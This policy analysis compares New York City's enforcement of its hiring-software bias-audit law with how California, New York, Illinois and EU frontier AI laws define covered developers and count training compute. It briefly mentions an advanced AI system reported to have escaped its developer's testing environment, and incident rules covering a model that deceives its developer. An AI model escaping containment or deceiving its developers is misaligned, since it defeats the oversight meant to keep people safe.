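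The closest available count of employers that call themselves exempt comes from replies to Consumer Reports. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 (88%) said that Local Law 144 did not apply to them. The sample is very small and self-selected. The 23 include both employers that use no hiring software and employers that use it but consider it out of scope, and the researchers could not check whether any of them were right. The replies still suggest that employers usually say the law does not apply to them when asked.

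### Later counts, and employers that gave up their tools

Published audits remained uncommon after the first few months. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published under the law up to early November 2024. After hundreds of hours of searching, they had found 44 reports containing 116 audits of particular tools and positions. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue. According to an industry report, more than 98% of those companies use software to manage job applications. Such software often includes some automated screening, but the 98% figure can't be used as the share of employers the law covers, for the same reasons that apply to the 75% figure.

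The same team looked for 2024 successors to 25 audit reports from 2023 and could find only 13. The law forbids employers to keep using a tool more than a year after its last audit. A missing second audit is more suspicious than never having published one, because employers who published a first had apparently accepted that the law applied to them. Still, some may have dropped the tool, changed how they used it or moved the report to another page. The researchers also noticed new audits replacing old ones at the same web address, which makes it hard to reconstruct what an employer published and when.

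A poor result evidently doesn't always stop an employer from publishing its audit. Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits they collected. In the earlier *Null Compliance*, only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8, and the researchers suspected that employers were withholding worse ones. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the newer study counts an audit if any one of its many ratios is below 0.8.

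Anecdotal evidence suggests that some employers gave up hiring tools because of the law. One company told the Cornell researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for jobs in New York City. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service in 2024 that he had heard of employers "foregoing use of AI processes, even though they were previously using it". Some of his clients worried that they would reach fewer diverse candidates, particularly in fields such as private equity, where firms have often recruited by word of mouth. Nobody has counted these employers, but they show that some audits are missing for an innocent reason, because the law led employers not to use the tools.

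### The Comptroller's audit

The State Comptroller's December 2025 report, Audit 2024-N-6, covers DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. DCWP had reviewed 32 companies' bias audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, according to DLA Piper. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these included doubts about the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and the way companies had posted the results. Both write for DCI Consulting, which performs bias audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. The 17 are potential violations of particular requirements, and one company may account for several, so the count does not mean that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law.

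More importantly, all 32 companies had already published audits. DCWP took their names from publications by the Cornell researchers and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified employers with audits online. The comparison therefore tests whether DCWP can recognise a defective audit, and suggests that it often can't. It provides no evidence about employers that call themselves exempt, because none of them could have been in the sample, so "17 out of 32" can't be used to estimate how many New York employers evade the law.

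The Comptroller's tests of the complaint system are more relevant to exempt employers, because DCWP hears about an employer that has published nothing mainly through complaints. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to 311, the city's telephone line for public services, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to send the complaint to the employer. DCWP's website had no explicit guidance on how to complain about hiring software. Hoodline (2026), a local news site, reports that the Comptroller found only two complaints about these tools.

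Better telephone routing would probably help only a little, because few applicants know that software has screened them. The 950 applicants in the opening example would each receive only an ordinary rejection email.

The audit also addresses how DCWP decides which tools the law covers. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) reports that DCWP admitted it had limited technical expertise and had arranged for help from the city's Office of Technology and Innovation, but did not consistently use that help when determining whether a tool was an AEDT. So DCWP did sometimes check whether a tool was covered. Data on how often it did so, and how often it disagreed with the employer, would be much better evidence about wrongful exemptions than the 32 reviews are.

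DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. According to Timko and Schmidt, it accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised clearer instructions for complaints, better tracking, more help from the technology office, and interviews and demonstrations of tools where needed. But it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

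DCWP's statement about non-compliance is probably true, but an agency that waits for complaints and receives two would have no evidence of widespread non-compliance even if it existed. DCWP declined the recommendations most likely to produce such evidence.

Vilda Vera Mayuga, who then led DCWP, told a City Council committee that the agency was not an expert in artificial intelligence or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law when the Council passed it (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first". DCWP had held roundtables, sent information to community and business groups and published answers to common questions. This may have helped employers who wanted to comply, but it was unlikely to affect an employer whose lawyer had already concluded that the law didn't apply.

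### Whether DCWP must wait for a complaint

The Cornell study and the Comptroller's audit differ on whether Local Law 144 lets DCWP enforce it proactively. *Null Compliance* states that enforcement relies on complaints and that the law gives DCWP no proactive power to investigate companies or obtain evidence from them. According to Timko and Schmidt's account of the audit, the law allows proactive enforcement, but DCWP rarely attempts it.

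Both could be accurate, because an agency may have general powers that a particular law doesn't repeat. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's briefing for clients, says that DCWP can investigate and bring cases, and that its commissioner can issue subpoenas. But the briefing is mainly about consumer protection law, so it doesn't prove that all these powers extend to hiring software. Blair told SHRM that under other laws DCWP does "go in and investigate on their own initiative".

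The Comptroller's position is more convincing, at least on whether DCWP may open an inquiry. Perhaps the best evidence is DCWP's own behaviour. It chose the 32 companies from published research rather than from complaints, and when it explained to the Comptroller why it relied on complaints, it cited a shortage of resources, not a lack of legal authority. It is less clear how far the agency could force an employer to hand over records about a tool that the employer considers exempt.

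Such records may not exist anyway. In 2023 the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) advised employers to keep a list of all the electronic tools they used in hiring, how they used them, and what other methods they used to evaluate candidates. The list would be very helpful to an inspector checking a claimed weight of 30%, but DCWP suggested it only as a compliance tip, alongside advice to consult experts.

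### Enforcement in 2026

DCWP has become more aggressive since then. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's commissioner, Samuel Levine, formerly ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer agency. WilmerHale reports that DCWP now has more money and staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. It advises companies to list their automated employment decision tools. In a speech in the autumn of 2026, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026).

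The city does not appear to have announced any fines under Local Law 144, more than three years after enforcement began. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action of any kind under the law when they published in 2025. The Comptroller's audit describes such actions as rare rather than non-existent, so the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) may have dealt with a few employers privately. The agency's prominent cases have concerned other matters. Early in the year, it sent warning letters to employment agencies, which Local Law 144 also covers, but the letters were about illegal fees and misleading paperwork. DoorDash agreed to pay $131.5 million after a city investigation found that it had underpaid workers, according to Law360's *DoorDash To Pay $131.5M To Settle NYC Delivery Pay Probe*.

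City Council members have proposed giving DCWP an Office of Artificial Intelligence Oversight. Under the bill, which Hoodline reported in May 2026, the office would run an online complaint portal, do public outreach and recommend enforcement actions. A portal would solve the problem of misdirected telephone calls, but it would still depend on applicants suspecting that software rejected them. An employer that considers its tool exempt has no duty under Local Law 144 to tell them.

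## How frontier AI laws decide who must report

New York City's hiring law applies to the employer that uses a tool, whoever built it, while frontier AI laws apply to the company that trained the model. Under New York State's RAISE Act, companies that only use, host or build applications on other developers' models are not frontier developers, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's briefing *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). A bank that runs its customer service on another company's model therefore owes no reports under the act, however much it relies on that model. Whether a company must report depends on how it trained its models and on its revenue.

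California's SB 53 and the EU AI Act were in force at the start of December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on January 1, 2027.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute line | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^25, as a presumption |
| Revenue line | Over $500 million a year, for the heavier duties | The same | The same | None |
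| Who is covered | Companies that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the compute line | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in the state | Largely the same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" |
| Main reporting duties | A report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days; for large developers, a safety framework and risk summaries | Much the same, but incident reports within 72 hours; large developers also register with the state | Much the same; large developers also register and pay for a yearly independent audit | Notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents |
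| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Start | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | August 2, 2025; Commission enforcement from August 2, 2026 |

The American figure of 10^26 comes from President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which required developers of larger models to report to the federal government until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. California legislators copied the figure into SB 1047, the vetoed predecessor of SB 53.

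### California's two groups of developers

SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). It applies only to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. A foundation model that takes more than 10^26 operations to train is a "frontier model", and the company that trains it is a "frontier developer". A company that used 3 × 10^26 operations to train a model that only designs proteins could plausibly argue that it is not a foundation model and that SB 53 does not apply.

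A company also becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to take past 10^26. Outsiders cannot easily check this intention, but the uncertainty ends if the run passes that amount.

A frontier developer counts as "large", and has considerably more obligations, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

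| | Every frontier developer | Large frontier developers only |
|---|---|---|
| With each new model | Publish seven basic facts about the developer and the model | Also summarise catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Safety framework | – | Write, publish and follow one, and review it every year |
| Risks from internal use | – | Send the Office of Emergency Services a summary every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
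| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | – |
| Honesty | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | Nor about following the framework |
| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers or violations | Also provide an anonymous reporting channel |

Mayer Brown (2025) lists the seven facts: the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the model's release date, the languages it handles, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. None of these is about danger, so a smaller frontier developer can comply with a page of information that most companies would put on their websites anyway.

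Smaller developers also face no fine, because SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers and New York's legislators used the same wording. If a company with $400 million in revenue fails to report an incident, it breaks the law in both states, but neither law's penalty clause applies to it. The revenue threshold therefore determines both how much a developer must disclose and whether the attorney general can fine it for disclosing nothing.

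### New York, Illinois and the European Union

The amended RAISE Act uses California's definitions almost word for word but gives New York more ways to find out who is covered. Under the amended act (New York State Senate, 2026), large developers must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, naming their main owners and a contact person. They must renew the statement at least every two years and pay a share of the office's costs. A developer that fails to file can owe $1,000 for each day of delay. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed.

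New York City has no such list for hiring tools. The state's list will still depend on companies classifying themselves, since a company that believes it is below the threshold will not file. But journalists and competitors will be able to see who is missing. The office can also make rules and may add reporting requirements, though the Act does not expressly let it change the compute or revenue thresholds. Starting in 2028, it must report on incidents every year and can recommend changes to the legislature.

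Illinois became the third state with a frontier law when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes it as based largely on the two earlier laws. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the main difference is that large developers must hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year. California's legislators had considered a similar requirement and dropped it.

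The amendments to the Illinois bill mostly changed how its duties work rather than who must follow them. *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that legislators clarified who may be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential business information. They did so in response to Senate Republicans, the state's emergency management agency, the advocacy group Secure AI and Anthropic, a frontier developer. They also ruled out lawsuits by private citizens and delayed the main duties until 2028.

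The EU AI Act sets its compute threshold ten times lower. It has no minimum revenue requirement, so a startup with no customers has the same duties as Google once its model counts as posing systemic risk. The European Commission can designate individual models below the threshold. It can also change the threshold through a delegated act, a regulation that takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. No American state has given a regulator the power to change its threshold, though California nearly did.

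### Proposals for a federal law

Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would cover the same developers and might override the state laws, a step known as preemption. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft that would preempt state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). On July 23 they introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the House referred to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). In September, Senate negotiators were working on a separate draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Neither proposal appears to have become law by early December, so the state laws have not been preempted.

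The FRONTIER Act would draw the line around large developers quite differently. According to Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a developer would be "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one would have more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending. Two invented companies, both with models above 10^26 operations, show how much this would change:

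- Company A takes in $100 million a year and spends $2 billion on developing AI. It would be large under the federal bill but not in California.
- Company B takes in $2 billion and spends $300 million. It is large in California but would not be under the federal bill.

Company A is probably the better match for what legislators worry about, since it spends far more on building powerful models. Revenue is a poor indicator of that spending because investors often pay for the training. But spending is harder to define than revenue, and a company might try to book it as something else. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) partly addresses this by counting money spent on AI development, training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company treats it for accounting or tax.

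### How legislators narrowed California's bill

A version of SB 53 from early July 2025 had no revenue threshold. Any company that had trained, or begun to train, a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations was a "large developer" with all the bill's duties, according to the Assembly privacy committee's July 2025 analysis. The committee then added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid burdening smaller startups.

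By September 2025, legislators had raised the limit to $500 million. The committee's analysis that month lists this among 13 changes that narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". Other changes removed the independent audits due to start in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and took contractors out of the whistleblower protections.

The final law's higher revenue limit reduced the duties of some frontier developers, but the law also slightly increased the duties of the smallest ones. Under the July amendments, a developer with $300 million in revenue would have had to publish a full safety protocol. Under the final law, it must provide only the basic report and incident reports. A developer with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July version, which had only one group of developers, but it must now provide the basic report. Nobody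 can fine the smallest developers under SB 53 for failing to do so.

A less noticed change, which may have mattered more, reduced the number of models covered. Under the July text, a company that crossed the compute threshold with one model would also have had duties for its other foundation models, including smaller ones. To leave a model out of its safety protocol, the company would have had to explain why that model posed no material catastrophic risk, and outsiders could have judged the explanation. The September version covers only models that are themselves above 10^26 operations, so a developer that trains a smaller model on the outputs of its largest one may now be able to release the smaller model without a transparency report.

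Legislators also removed the Attorney General's power to update the definition of a large developer. From 2027, the Attorney General's regulations would have replaced the figure in the statute, with annual updates to keep pace with the technology. California's Department of Technology now reviews the definitions each year instead, but it can only recommend changes, so the definition is slower to broaden or narrow. Even the July text, though, expressly barred the Attorney General from adding poorer developers, or ones well behind the frontier, by regulation. If the Attorney General found that such developers could cause a catastrophe, the text allowed only a report to the legislature with a proposal.

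The definition of a reportable incident also narrowed. In July it included any loss of control of a model that caused death, injury or damage to "rights in money or property". Under the final law, an incident must cause death or bodily injury to be reportable, unless it amounts to a catastrophe as the law defines it or the model deceived its developer in a way that materially raised the risk of one.

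This change is relevant to real events. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Erin Houchin described an advanced AI system that had escaped its developer's testing environment that same week. Suppose such a system breaks into another company's network and the victim spends $5 million on repairs. The July wording would fairly clearly have required a report. Under the enacted wording, the developer could conclude that it has nothing to report if nobody was hurt and the model did not deceive anyone at the company that built it. A law can therefore cover the right developer without requiring it to report the event legislators most want to know about.

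California's Attorney General has since sued OpenAI over cybersecurity incidents. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) announces the suit, which alleges that the company misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. The case is unlikely to test SB 53's coverage definition, because OpenAI is well above the revenue threshold and could hardly argue that it is not a frontier developer.

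The September analysis is much more direct about why the bill changed than anything New York City published about its hiring rules, but it does not match each change to the group that wanted it. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which both represent technology companies, opposed the bill outright. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it. Industry was not united here either, since Anthropic supported the bill.

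### How New York's law came to resemble California's

The RAISE Act started with a different approach, based on how much a developer spent on computing. The first version, from March 2025, defined a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million worth of computing to train. It also included any model made by distilling such a model. By the time the legislature passed the bill in June, its sponsors had limited the distilled models to those that cost more than $5 million to distil. A developer had duties only if it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025).

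The cost condition would have become a problem as computing got cheaper. Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour. It performs 1.44 × 10^18 operations in an hour, so 10^26 operations take

10^26 / (1.44 × 10^18) ≈ 69 million chip-hours

and cost about $139 million. If the rent falls to $1.40, the same training run costs about $97 million and the model drops out of the definition, although it is exactly as capable as before. The bill based the calculation on average published cloud prices in the United States when training began, so a developer could not escape merely by negotiating a discount. It might have escaped by waiting a year.

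Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the condition that legislators rewrite it. In her approval memo, she set out the changes they had agreed on and wrote that she was pleased to sign "on the basis of this agreement" (quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, 2025). She signed the amended version on March 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

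The amendment removed both cost conditions and the clause on distilled models. It also replaced the $100 million spending test for large developers with California's $500 million revenue test. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes this as narrowing the group with the heavier duties. That is true for a company like Company A, which spends heavily and earns little. But the amendment also brought in developers that the June bill left out entirely. For example, a developer that trains a model above 10^26 operations for $80 million must now file at least the basic report.

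The amended law imposes much lighter duties than the June bill. It drops the ban on deploying a model that created "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", and it cuts the maximum penalties to a tenth of their earlier level, from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation. It also replaces the June bill's definition of safety incidents, which included a model acting without a user's request if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm, with California's narrower list. However, New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added a register of large developers. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* also notes that several important provisions survived.

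Hochul formally demanded these changes. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that they followed pressure from the technology industry, which clashed with the sponsors' wish for stronger rules, but does not say which companies asked for which changes. Industry pressure is a likely explanation for the weaker duties and penalties. The new coverage definition has a simpler explanation, which is that California already had a law by December and New York could copy its definition.

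### The case for covering few developers

The most familiar argument for a revenue limit, that it protects small companies, is weak now but will get stronger with time. At the prices assumed above, training a model with more than 10^26 operations costs well over $100 million, so a company that can do it is not small in the ordinary sense, and a compliance officer would add very little to its costs. If computing keeps getting cheaper and the threshold stays where it is, universities and modest startups will eventually cross it with models that are no longer remarkable, and a revenue limit will spare them most of the paperwork.

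A better argument rests on the purpose of these laws. They address catastrophes, which are most likely to come from the most capable models, and a regulator with a small staff will learn more from ten serious reports than from a thousand routine ones. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Scott Franklin defended the FRONTIER Act in these terms, saying that it focuses on "the handful of companies" developing the most advanced models. The argument would probably appeal to New York City's consumer agency, which had many employers to supervise under its hiring law and no new resources for the work.

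This argument supports a definition that identifies the most dangerous models, but it does not particularly support a revenue limit. A company's income does not directly affect whether its model can help someone build a weapon, and California's legislators were considering a definition without a revenue limit in July 2025.

Developers also want the same rules everywhere. A company that has to run three different tests to learn whether three states cover it will spend money on lawyers without making anyone safer. The states have done rather well at avoiding this. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), California, New York and Illinois have "effectively established a de facto national compliance standard", because developers will offer the same models nationwide, including in all three states. On coverage, at least, this somewhat weakens Representative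 Scott Peters's complaint about a "fifty-state patchwork", which he made in support of the FRONTIER Act. The states still differ on audits, deadlines and registration.

Uniform definitions have a drawback that their supporters rarely mention. If three states use different definitions, one state's law may cover a dangerous model that another's misses, but if they share a definition, a model that falls outside it escapes all three laws. New York's distillation clause was one of the few provisions in any of these bills that would have covered models the other states did not, and legislators deleted it when they aligned the laws. The EU's lower threshold now provides most of the remaining backup, but only for models that their developers offer in Europe.

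### How many developers the laws cover

Only a handful of models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. This is an estimate, since developers often keep their training compute secret, and it may already be too low. Europe's threshold of 10^25 operations covers more models. The research group Epoch AI had identified over 30 above that level by mid-2025.

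No official count of the companies seems to exist. There must be fewer companies than models, because the leading developers have each trained several. If each company had trained three, the roughly 30 models projected for 2027 would come from about ten companies, some of which might fall below the revenue threshold. New York's register should provide the first official list of large developers in 2027.

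No one appears to have checked systematically which developers have published everything that SB 53 requires. Anthropic released a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect. In the RAISE Act, New York's legislators acknowledged that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but found that not all of them provided consistent and sufficient information. Counting published frameworks would be only a first step, because a company can publish one that omits much of what the law requires.

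Such a count would be far easier than the Cornell researchers' search for hiring audits, because the students could not know which employers used a covered tool. At most a few dozen companies could be covered here, and there is little doubt about the compute or revenue of the best known. If one of those published no framework, outsiders could reasonably call it a violation. The doubtful cases are private companies that disclose neither figure and may be close to a threshold. A state official could write to all of them in an afternoon and ask for both figures.

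## How training compute is counted and where the count can be disputed

A developer that received such a letter could look up its revenue in its accounts, but it would have to decide how to calculate its training compute. There is no agreed standard for this, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*. Researchers' estimates usually include only the final run of "pre-training", the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Frontier AI laws also count later stages, but they differ on what else to include.

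The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the most detailed instructions for counting training compute. The Commission will follow them when it enforces the AI Act, but they do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the act authoritatively. The California and New York laws each cover the subject in one sentence.

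### Counting by architecture and by hardware

The Commission lets developers use any method that they believe is accurate to within 30%, and it gives formulas for two common ones.

Counting by architecture starts from the model's design and uses the shortcut C = 6ND. For a model with 500 billion active parameters and 30 trillion training tokens,

C = 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This is nine times the European threshold but 10% short of California's.

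Counting by hardware starts from the chips:

C = number of chips × seconds of use × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips reach. It is well below 100%, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. Suppose the developer trained its model on 30,000 chips for 90 days, and each chip can perform 10^15 operations per second. At full speed, the total would be about 2.33 × 10^26 operations. At 40% utilisation it is 9.3 × 10^25, and at 45% it is 1.05 × 10^26. The run crosses California's threshold at about 43%, so a modest change in this one assumption can decide whether the law covers it. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples, which would give 1.17 × 10^26.

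After the run, the developer knows how many tokens the model processed, so it doesn't need to guess the utilisation. It can divide 9 × 10^25 by 2.33 × 10^26 to get 38.6%. The assumed figure matters more to a developer still planning a run, and to outsiders who know roughly how many chips a company has but not the size of its model.

Even a developer with perfect records must decide which operations to include. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate results from the prediction step and recalculate them when the algorithm corrects the model's errors. Repeating the whole prediction step raises the count from about six operations per parameter and token to eight, which would raise a total of 9 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26. The Commission allows developers to leave out the repeated operations. SB 53 has no such exception and covers any foundation model "trained using" more than 10^26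 operations. A developer could reasonably argue that the repeated operations shouldn't count because they teach the model nothing new, but its chips did perform them.

The shortcut also omits the computation that relates each token to the ones before it. The Commission treats this as negligible for large models, though it grows with the length of the texts. In the example, an addition of just over 11% from any source would put the total above California's threshold.

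The Commission's 30% margin also creates some uncertainty, because a developer may estimate 8 × 10^24 operations in good faith when the true figure is 1.04 × 10^25, above the European threshold. The guidelines therefore require developers to estimate compute before the main run and to keep monitoring it if the estimate is below the threshold. Developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it. California and New York specify neither a margin of error nor a method for estimating compute.

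### What goes into the total

Under SB 53, the compute total "shall include" the original training run and any later "fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" (text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same sentence. The Commission's principle is broader, that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and it gives examples.

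| Computation | In the total under SB 53 and RAISE? | In the total under the Commission's guidelines? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Training a separate model that grades answers | Not specified | No |
| Tests and safety evaluations | Not specified | No |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | Not specified | No |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Not specified | Yes |
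| Generating private synthetic data | Not specified | Yes, including discarded samples |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not specified | No |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Not specified | No |

Compute that the American laws don't mention might still count toward the total. The laws provide only that the total "shall include" certain things, so an attorney general could argue that it includes others, such as the compute used to generate data. A developer could answer that legislators listed what they cared about and that generating data is not training.

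All three current laws count the compute used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, which is their clearest improvement on earlier rules. Pistillo and Villalobos point out that President Biden's 2023 order left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted, so a developer might have stopped pre-training just below the threshold and called the rest of the training fine-tuning.

Developers can still dispute which computation counts for reinforcement learning. In this stage, the model writes answers to problems, software or another model grades them, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make good answers more likely. Suppose the 500-billion-parameter model writes 3 trillion tokens of answers and then learns from all of them. Writing takes about two operations per parameter for each token, or 3 × 10^24 in total, and learning takes about six, or 9 × 10^24. If the developer adds only the learning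 to its earlier 9 × 10^25, the total is 9.9 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold. Adding the writing too raises the total to 1.02 × 10^26, and the developer is covered. The second count fits the phrase "computing for" reinforcement learning more naturally, since the model would have nothing to learn from without the answers.

Failed runs are easier to count. Suppose a developer abandons a run after 6 × 10^25 operations, starts again from scratch and finishes a model with 7 × 10^25. It has performed 1.3 × 10^26 operations in total, but under the Commission's principle only the 7 × 10^25 count, because the abandoned operations did not make the finished model more capable. SB 53's reference to "the original training run" probably gives the same total. If the developer instead started the second run from a saved copy of the first model, the operations that produced that copy would count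 in Europe. In California, the developer may be covered regardless of the count if it intended the abandoned run to pass 10^26 operations.

Developers can also combine models, for example by averaging the parameters of two versions. The Commission tells them to include the training compute of every model they combine, but it doesn't explain how to count a base model that those models share. If a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 operations, fine-tunes two copies with 5 × 10^23 each, and merges them, counting the base once gives 9 × 10^24, below the European threshold. Adding up the full history of each copy gives 1.7 × 10^25, above it. Counting the base once is surely right, because the developer performed those operations only once. SB 53 and RAISE have no rule on merging. Merging takes almost no computation, so a developer that counted only the larger model's history and the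 merge itself could leave out most of the smaller model's training.

Synthetic data, or model-generated training data, leaves a larger gap. In the Commission's example, a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the operations for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten. But the guidelines exclude failed experiments in data generation whose results the developer discards. A developer that generates ten batches and keeps one could therefore describe the other nine either as rejected samples, which count, or as failed experiments, which don't. As with the choice New York City gives employers, the company's description of its own procedure changes the result, though here the Commission can ask to see the documentation it expects developers to keep.

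The exclusion for public data makes sense because a company that collects text from the internet can't tell how much of it came from a model, let alone how much compute that model used. But the exclusion isn't limited to data published by others, so a developer could apparently release its own synthetic data and subtract the compute used to generate it. Few developers would do this with their best data just to avoid European duties, because competitors could then train on it too.

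### Changes to another company's model

Many companies build on models that other companies have trained. In Europe, a company that modifies such a model becomes responsible for the result if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a relative figure because training a large model takes more operations than training a small one on the same data.

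The rule applies only to companies other than the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that anything the original developer does after the main training run, or pays someone else to do, counts as part of the same model. A developer therefore can't restart the count by renaming its next update. When a customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's online service, it is less clear who is modifying it, and the Commission suggests looking at who controls the model's weights.

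When the original model is large, a third of its training compute is a lot. If the original took 9 × 10^25 operations, another company could add 2.9 × 10^25 without meeting the test, although that is nearly three times the amount at which a new model is presumed risky. The European Commission expects few companies to meet the test at present, and its *General FAQ* presents this as a deliberate way to spare businesses that make ordinary adaptations.

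Pistillo and Villalobos suggested a much lower figure for the United States. They found that fine-tuning improves a language model's performance by a statistically significant 2% or so once it uses 14.4% of the original compute, and they recommended counting fine-tuning compute towards the threshold when it exceeds 15% of the original. A 2% gain is hardly a "significant change", so this doesn't show that the Commission's figure is wrong. Their other evidence is more worrying, because developers of three model families used less than 10% of the original compute for fine-tuning, which could still improve performance considerably on narrow tasks such as mathematics. Narrow tasks matter to a safety law because a model needs only one dangerous skill to cause harm.

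The one-third rule can also leave nobody responsible for a model above the European threshold. Suppose company A trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, and company B adds 2.5 × 10^24. The final model took 1.05 × 10^25 operations in total, but A stayed below the threshold and B added less than a third of A's compute. Neither company, under the Commission's test, has the duties that apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission could still designate the model. It could also decide that B's change was significant, because it treats the one-third figure as only an indication.

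If B doesn't know how much compute A used and can't estimate it, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk. Under this rule, a company that modifies the 9 × 10^25 model would take on legal duties at a ninth of the compute that would trigger them if the original developer had published its figure.

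SB 53 has no rule like this. Its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047, did, and it covered anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass the threshold. If B adds 2 × 10^25 operations to A's 9 × 10^25, the total for the finished model is 1.1 × 10^26, which is above the threshold of 10^26. But on the most natural reading, neither A nor B is a frontier developer, because each used less than 10^26 itself.

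Another reading would count the compute from A's original run toward B's total, since SB 53's total includes the original run as well as later changes. Under that reading, a startup that spent a few thousand dollars adjusting a frontier model would become a frontier developer, which legislators probably didn't intend.

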